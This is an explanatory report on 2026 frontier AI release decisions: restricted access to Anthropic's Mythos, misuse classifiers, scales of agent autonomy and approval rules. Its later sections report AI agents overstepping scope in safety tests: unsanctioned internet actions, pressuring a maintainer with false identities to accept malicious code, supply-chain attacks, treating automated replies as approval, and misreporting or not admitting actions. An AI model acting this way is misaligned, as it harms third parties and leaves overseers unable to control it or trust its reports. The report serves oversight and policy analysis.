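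The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provided an outside check by running Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. A full attack on this range takes 32 steps, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reprints the institute's conclusion that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But real companies may notice a failed attempt and respond, so the result is better evidence of the model's skill than of the danger to a well-defended firm.

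Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, including some who might not deploy them safely. It therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

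Partners were to use the model for defence. According to the Anthropic statement quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*, they could look for weaknesses in their own systems, test compiled programs without the source code, secure devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins). They could also scan open-source code that other organisations rely on.

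Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, after working for several weeks with the existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

### Fable and Mythos

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, alongside a restricted version called Mythos 5. US government directives soon forced Anthropic to withdraw both temporarily. It has since kept the two names for each new generation. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing useful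 work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers in Fable, the public version, block high-risk cyber tasks, including penetration testing and writing exploits, and most biology research. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology ones. An honest user who is blocked by mistake therefore gets some help rather than a refusal.

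In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That could be true if most of the blocks it removed were mistakes, but the drop alone can't confirm this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

The restricted version's advantage may be smaller than its separate name suggests. On an Anthropic test with 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which is sold to the public, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, or about 150 fewer. The test did not measure the ability to build attacks from these flaws, where Mythos may be further ahead. Still, the result suggests that protecting the public depends at least as much on the safeguards around widely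 available models as on limiting which organisations can use Mythos.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has since said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after the April announcement. Amodei seems to be counting from about 24 February, when employees started using the first version of Mythos, 105 days before Fable's release. Software makers outside the company had at most 63 days before a public version existed, and those who joined late had less.

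### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. When it paused parts of its work on the model in August, Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That can only be true of development, not release, since Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview off general sale for the same reason.

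OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview for two months before any public version existed. Astra's testers had no comparable period of early access, so the safeguards on the public version had to work from the first day. However, OpenAI had tightened controls on its own use of the model before release.

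Google's approach is harder to assess. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. That alone doesn't show concern about misuse, because a company that was short of computing power or wanted a few customers to find faults early would do the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, says Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, the limits on Argon did not delay the rest of the product line for long.

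### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause delayed some launches.

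Press reports often merged the pause in general releases with other measures Amodei described in the same essay. CyberScoop's summary, for example, says that Anthropic is delaying the release of its latest model to gain six weeks, but the six-week delay applies to pre-training a future model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* correctly treats the two separately. Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause in general releases has no fixed length and will end when Anthropic judges that the classifiers are good enough.

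A CNN report carried by Scripps News noted that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks before the essay. Amodei gives no start date and names no model in the quoted passage, so Anthropic may have paused after 9 November, or it may have paused earlier and still released Fable 5.2 because its classifiers were adequate for that model. Either way, the pause concerns models more capable than those already on sale.

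Existing customers therefore lose nothing. The pause also applies only to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new version of Mythos to approved organisations. The pause is consistent with the company's decision to block fewer requests in Fable 5.2, because a classifier that misses one attack in twenty may be acceptable when a successful attacker gains a modest advantage, but unacceptable when the next model could do far more damage.

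Outsiders can't measure how much the pause delayed launches without knowing which ones it affected or when they would otherwise have happened. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarising Axios's report on dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI, does say both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones, which suggests that Anthropic had something to hold back.

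### Whether a head start works

The case for restricted access depends on three conditions. Defenders must be able to use the extra time it gives them to make systems safer. Attackers must lack an equivalent model during that time. And the developer must be able to keep the approved group small enough that attackers don't gain access to the model through it.

The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found are good evidence that defenders used their time. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it. The company's red team reported in April that almost none of the flaws it had found had been fixed, and the company's June figure for partners is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed. A model that speeds up only the search for flaws could leave maintainers with a longer list of known flaws still to fix.

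Mozilla's experience with Firefox is more encouraging. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", as one would expect if defenders were gaining ground. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures, so the earlier rounds had still missed a lot. Firefox has a professional security team, unlike many small open-source projects.

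A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that opposes most delays, accepts that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, and that developers can block biological requests with less harm to defenders. In biology, therefore, keeping dangerous help from attackers matters more than giving defenders a few months' lead.

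How long attackers go without an equivalent of a restricted model depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download these and run them outside the developer's control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The date these estimates imply for a freely available equivalent of Mythos Preview depends on when one starts counting.

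| Starting point | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 24 February | 24 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Announcement, 7 April | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 9 October 2026 | 9 January 2027 |

The announcement is the most natural starting point for measuring the lag, because such comparisons usually use the dates on which models become known. Defenders would then have had until some time between August and November. The first public release could matter more if rivals catch up partly through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Rivals can't easily distil a model they can't access, so restricting access may lengthen the lag that makes the restriction worthwhile.

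Amodei's estimate is compatible with these figures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI, gives his view that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than a year. All these figures describe typical gaps between developers, but an attacker needs only one exception, such as stolen weights or a jailbreak for a public model from another company that is nearly as capable.

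A four-month lag can still be useful if it recurs with each new model. By the time attackers have something like Mythos Preview, approved defenders may have its successor and can search the same software for vulnerabilities again. But the developer has to give defenders each new model first, and defenders have to finish most of their repairs in each round.

About 50 approved organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, and the June expansion raised the number to around 200. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Freedom Bunker claims that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day, but gives no source.

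A breach of this kind is less serious than a leak of the weights because the model still runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the company can close the account once it notices the intrusion. How much the intruder gains before then depends on how closely Anthropic watches its approved customers.

Access to Mythos has widened further since June. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as limited to authorised organisations, but Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use it without individual vetting for cyber work. They do so through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This is narrower than open access because the customer gets a scanner rather than a model that will take any instruction, but it extends the benefits to firms that would never have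 been launch partners. The risk is that a list of flaws in widely used open-source code is as valuable to an attacker as to a defender.

The evidence therefore suggests that restricted access can give the makers of major software a few months to find flaws before attackers have similar tools. That isn't long enough to fix everything, and the protection weakens as the developer approves more users.

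### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this kind of restraint can make the world less safe even when it prevents some misuse. The essay focuses on a different danger, takeover by an AI system or a small group of people. It assumes that a company will use each model internally to help build the next one, so the aims of a model powerful enough to take over would depend on the earlier model that did the research and the people who controlled it. If that earlier model had bad aims or served only a few people, withholding its successor from the public would come too late.

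Delay also widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else knows about. Company leaders and a few officials might see a rapid advance months before legislators, journalists or independent scientists could react to it. Safety researchers outside the company would be studying weaker models. The public would also lose useful applications, including tools that help people reason and coordinate. If the company eventually released a much stronger model, society would have to adapt to a sudden jump instead of a series of small ones.

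The essay says that a programme like Glasswing misses most of the benefits of public release. The list of launch partners supports the essay's concern about concentrated power. Most of the partners are very large companies, and Google and Amazon are also Anthropic shareholders. Small software firms, hospitals and universities that were not on the list had to rely on others to find flaws in the software they used.

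The essay tentatively concludes that a developer shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. It also tentatively suggests that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of global catastrophe from models at that level was low. On misuse alone, it argues that delay is good in the near term, uncertain in its effects over one to five years, and probably bad in the long run. It says the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or distil it, which would speed up the whole field.

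Defenders of restricted access can accept much of this and still defend what Anthropic did in April. A flaw in a hospital's software can cause deaths without threatening humanity, so a low risk of global catastrophe isn't enough to justify immediate release. The essay also favours delay in the near term, which is when thousands of newly discovered flaws have no fix. Waiting two months could prevent a wave of attacks that nobody could undo, and the developer could still release the model afterwards.

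Splitting the model in two also answers part of the objection. People who use Fable can see how well the underlying model writes code, reasons and does most kinds of science. Outside testers such as AISI can measure the abilities those users can't see, such as attacking computers and helping with biology research, and publish the results. This informs the public about the danger without giving everyone access to the dangerous abilities. It works less well for abilities that nobody thought to test, which ordinary users often discover first.

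The reply is weaker when a company keeps a model entirely to itself, because the public and outside defenders learn little from it while employees can still use it to build its successor. Anthropic's November measures partly meet the essay's condition because the company limited internal use of one model as well as pausing general releases. According to Business Today's summary, some people at the companies are considering a middle course, offering customers the newest models only through specialised products for businesses, science and mathematics. That would spread more of the benefits, but outsiders would still know little about what the full model could do.

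Under any of these arrangements, the developer decides who counts as a legitimate defender. *After Mythos*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls Anthropic's voluntary restraint commendable but says it doesn't amount to a system of governance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattack and biological weapons, and that the government have the power to block a release, with protections against political favouritism. His proposal would deal with a company that releases too much, but it would not give a hospital or researcher wrongly turned away by a company any right to use the model.

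## Deciding how much an AI agent may do on its own

Limiting who can use a model does not prevent the mistakes it makes for honest customers. For example, an agent with access to a company's bank account can pay a forged invoice. A developer can therefore put a model on general sale but still withhold the freedom to act without asking.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

A model's capability is what it can do. Its autonomy is what it may do without asking, and its authority is the set of accounts, money and systems it can access. For example, a model might be able to operate a banking website and have a login for it, but need a person to approve each payment. That model has high capability, some authority and little autonomy.

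An agent often has access that lets it do more than it has permission to do. If a user asks an agent to find one email and logs it into the whole mailbox, the agent could delete every message, even though it only has permission to look for one. The user is then relying entirely on the model's training to keep it within scope.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise with capability. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they use to mean something close to authority. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but could run all day without supervision, while an agent with a browser, a terminal and a document editor could still stop regularly to consult its user.

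*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from July 2026, applies the same idea to companies that use agents. It sorts agents into five capability levels, and companies consider an agent's level when they decide how much autonomy to allow it, but the level does not settle the decision. A company could give an agent rated as a "senior operator" no more freedom than a junior one.

### Scales of autonomy

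Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies missing passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
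| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a different scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that uses this driving-based scale, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But some browser agents already reach Level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, because a user cannot intervene once a task has started. A simple program could be at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale and at the bottom of the driving-based one, so calling a product "Level 5" means little without naming the scale.

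*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) concludes that people give up more control with each increase in autonomy, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

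Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding approvals, then advice, until it reaches a pass mark. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. An independent body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting the application's code instead, which takes fewer resources. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first check but object that code does not show how the agent and its user interact.

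### Setting the permissions

A developer or customer has to make several practical choices before an agent starts work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of how companies make them. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not product tests, so an agent may have safeguards that it does not list.

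The first choice is which tools to give the agent. A tool that can read a customer database is safer than one that can also change it. Only eight of the 30 agents had documented limits of this kind on their tools. Tools also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. The attacker can then do what the agent is authorized to do, without knowing a password.

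The next decision is which credentials to give the agent. An agent logged in as the finance director can do everything the director can, whereas a separate account can be limited to the records the task needs. Website operators may also want to know when they are dealing with an agent. ChatGPT agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests cryptographically, so a site could verify where they came from. Six others made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome user's.

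The developer must then decide which actions need approval. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Five products offered a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen.

Limiting how long an agent works or how many steps it takes matters because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it will correctly complete about 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A person who checks the work every 20 steps can correct an error before the agent builds on it.

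The agent's records need to be complete and kept where it can't alter them. Ten of the 30 products showed detailed traces of actions and reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute. The UK's AISI found that models often did not admit to cheating on its cyber tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop it. Four products that run autonomously had none, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not a single agent. A company that depends on many agents will hesitate to shut them all down when only one looks suspicious.

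### One invoice at three levels of permission

Suppose a supplier emails a building firm an invoice for £4,800, and the firm asks an agent to pay it. Each case below uses the same model.

At the lowest level, the agent can read the firm's emails and purchase records but has no access to the bank. It matches the invoice to an order and a delivery note, then drafts the payment. The bookkeeper logs in and pays.

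At the middle level, the agent has a bank login that lets it prepare payments but not release them. The bookkeeper sees the amount, the account number and the matching order, and presses a button to approve the payment. The bookkeeper is now what Feng and colleagues call an approver.

At the highest level, the agent can release payments of up to £5,000, with a limit of £10,000 a day. It can pay only suppliers the firm has paid before, using the same account number. The bank enforces these rules, and the bookkeeper receives a list every evening.

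Suppose the invoice is forged and lists a fraudster's account number. At the lowest and middle levels, the firm is safe if the bookkeeper notices the new number, but at the highest level the bank refuses the payment even if nobody is looking. More autonomy can therefore be safer against a particular danger if the agent's authority is limited tightly enough.

The highest level does worse if a genuine supplier sends the same bill twice, because the second payment also satisfies the bank's rules. But as long as the agent cannot change those rules, the firm cannot lose more than £10,000 before the evening list arrives, however badly the model behaves.

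### How developers introduced computer-using agents

Developers limited who could use the first agents that could operate a browser like a person, and what those agents could do. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator asked for confirmation before significant steps, such as placing an order, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and declined banking transactions. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a browser version of Claude to 1,000 subscribers. It blocked the agent from whole categories of site, including financial services, and required confirmation before purchases.

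In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's abilities with OpenAI's research tools. As a precaution, the company rated it High for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took similar precautions in 2025 when tests could not rule out such help. The rating brought extra safeguards against dangerous biology requests. The confirmation steps addressed a separate risk, that the agent would do something its user did not want.

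By the end of 2025, products with similar abilities had very different defaults. The information in the table comes from Staufer and colleagues, except for Claude Code's approval setting, which Anthropic described in February 2026.

| Product | When a person must approve | Where the agent works | Published safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Every action, unless the user turns on automatic approval | The user's terminal | A system card for the agent |
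| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Sensitive steps such as checkout | A hosted virtual computer with limited network access | A system card for the agent |
| Comet (Perplexity) | No approval steps once a task starts | The user's browser, with no documented sandbox | No safety evaluation of the agent |
| Breeze (HubSpot) | Required by default, but agents triggered automatically can run without it | Mainly the customer's internal databases and tools | Penetration testing, without published results |

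Perplexity's Comet had the most autonomy and the least published evidence that this was safe, and security researchers found several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025. Like most agent makers in the Index, Perplexity relies on other companies' models for much of what its products do. A frontier developer that limits autonomy in its own app may therefore see customers remove those limits in their own products. HubSpot, in turn, leaves the choice to the business that sets up the agent.

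### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on what people do with these settings. It covers sessions in Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls (actions such as running a program or sending a message) from customers who use Anthropic's models through the API.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may stop using it before their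 750th session, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval even if nobody changed their habits.

The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so it probably reflects users' growing trust and ambition as well as better models. The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

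In the API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where supervision would be most useful.

These figures are highly uncertain. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. The researchers could not see how one API call led to the next, or whether a customer reviewed the results later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. Anthropic also sells agents, and it uses these figures to argue against rules that would require approval of every action.

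### When agents went beyond their scope

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Agents had to break into the simulation and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave them access to the live internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The models are not available to the public in this configuration.

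AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

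Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models never exceeded their scope in 44 runs. These rates could easily have been different, because most of the actions were part of one connected series, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

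AISI had given the agents more authority than the task allowed them to use. The agents did not break out of their sandboxes, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not specify how agents could and could not use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

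The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had a working stop control throughout but did not know they needed it until the discovery. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

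Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI then tested in a simulation whether it would do something similar. The models had no access to the real internet, and the cyber classifiers were again off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and it then proposed attacking targets outside the test. Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

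The main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The scenario was also based on past incidents, so the 29.2% rate is for circumstances likely to produce the fault and cannot be applied to ordinary office work. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such an attempt.

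Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a contrasting result from OpenAI's own test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both findings can be correct, because a model may stay within its authorised scope in one kind of task and exceed it in another. The 0% result also doesn't rule out violations, since a model that commits none in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. A developer that relaxed Astra's permissions because of this result would be assuming that customers' tasks resemble OpenAI's test more than AISI's. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it did not consider staying in scope a solved problem.

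AISI ran its later tests of Astra models without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than the researchers intended. AI security specialists made this error months after a serious incident, so ordinary businesses will probably make similar ones.

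### Limits written into a contract

When a customer builds a model into its own systems, a contract may be the developer's only way to limit the model's autonomy. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense was over two such limits. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

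Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier setting conditions on military operations. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Government officials later took different positions on Anthropic. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" on 1 September. Two days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company remained a supply chain risk for defence, six months after his department had imposed that designation.

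The department's strongest argument is that elected governments and the laws of war determine how armed forces use weapons, and a company's executives answer to neither voters nor commanders. Anthropic's strongest argument is that a developer knows its model's failures better than a buyer does, and that no manufacturer has to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A contract is a weak safeguard in any case, because a developer can enforce it only after learning of a breach, and the developer may see little of what happens on a classified network.

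The term "fully autonomous" also leaves a gap, because an officer who has five seconds to approve each target a model proposes is technically making the decision. If the officer approves every target, the result is close to what Anthropic refused to allow.

### Ask before anything irreversible

A popular compromise between constant approval and full autonomy is to let an agent work freely but make it ask before it does anything it cannot undo. By Anthropic's figures, this would take little of the user's time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask eight times. At 15 seconds per request, the user would spend two minutes on approvals, compared with more than four hours if every action needed approval.

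The rule protects people best when requests are rare and the person can check something the agent might have got wrong. For example, the building firm's bookkeeper can call a supplier to confirm a new account number before approving a payment. Even extensive monitoring afterwards would help less, because the money may already be gone.

Requiring human approval offers less protection when approving becomes a habit. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices for £4,800 in a year and five are forged. A careful bookkeeper who catches four loses the firm £4,800, while one who approves out of habit and catches only one loses it £19,200. In both cases, the records contain a person's approval for every payment. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

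The agent must also wait for an answer from someone entitled to give it. In AISI's simulation, Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission before attacking. Astra often asked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Training a model to ask was therefore not enough to stop it, so the software has to block the action until a person approves.

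The hardest cases are those in which the agent cannot tell whether an action is reversible. Deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists, but the agent may not know whether one does. Including a confidential name in a web search permanently discloses it, even though searching seems like only reading. An action can also become irreversible later. If an agent changes a supplier's stored account number on Thursday, the firm can undo the change until an automatic payment goes out on Friday. An agent that judged each step separately would see no reason to ask for approval.

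When an agent asks for approval more often, people read each request less carefully, so it is often better to make the agent's actions reversible than to tell it to ask whenever it is unsure. For example, if a bank holds the first payment to any new account number for a day, the bookkeeper has time to cancel it, even if the agent classified it as routine.

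## Withholding a model because of its own behaviour

A developer may also hold a model back because of how it behaves when a user gives it an ordinary task. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to tidy a list of suppliers. The agent deletes several accounts that it takes for duplicates, then reports that it only changed the formatting. A misuse classifier or an identity check would not have prevented this, because both the request and the user were legitimate.

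Limiting access to trusted users therefore helps less with this kind of fault than with misuse. If an agent oversteps in one of every 1,000 tasks, and 200 approved organisations each give it 5,000 tasks, it will overstep about 1,000 times, however carefully the developer chose those organisations. Approved users may also have more to lose, since a bank or a power company can connect an agent to systems that the public can't reach. Restricting access still reduces the number of tasks, and expert customers may notice faults sooner.

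### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI.

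Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI withheld the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports her saying that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both, though it had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. In tests it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported which actions it had taken.

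Overstepping and failing to admit it each make the other more dangerous. Suppose one model oversteps 1,000 times and admits it in 95% of cases. That leaves 50 oversteps that users can't undo because they don't know about them. If its successor oversteps 1,500 times and admits it in 80% of cases, the number of hidden oversteps rises to 300, six times as many, although overstepping has increased by only half.

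The reduction in laziness may be connected to the problem with scope. An agent that finds a folder locked can give up or look for another way in. Looking for another way in is useful if a software bug locked the folder, but not if the owner did. Jain told the *Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

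InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Journal*'s report, says OpenAI expects to train the model's base further with reinforcement learning and use it to create new GPT-6 models. OpenAI also plans to study the root causes of the faults. The decision to withhold the model was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced three days earlier. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the pause followed an incident with a different model.

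### What outside experts thought

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments made the next day. Fazl Barez, head of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way for outsiders to learn how the company made them. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove its cause.

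Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, welcomed the news as "one small step" but thought slowing down was the wrong goal. Newman-Griffis thought governments should set enforceable limits, and that companies had talked about slowing down more than they had changed. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, would slow deployment until developers have dealt with the risks, but continue the research needed to understand them. He noted that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so a model that sometimes ignores boundaries could be worse in a group.

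Baronchelli also compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison helps explain why OpenAI should have a standard, but not what the standard should be, since all brakes have some failure rate and every current agent sometimes oversteps. Baronchelli said that the information released so far doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

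### Models released with similar faults

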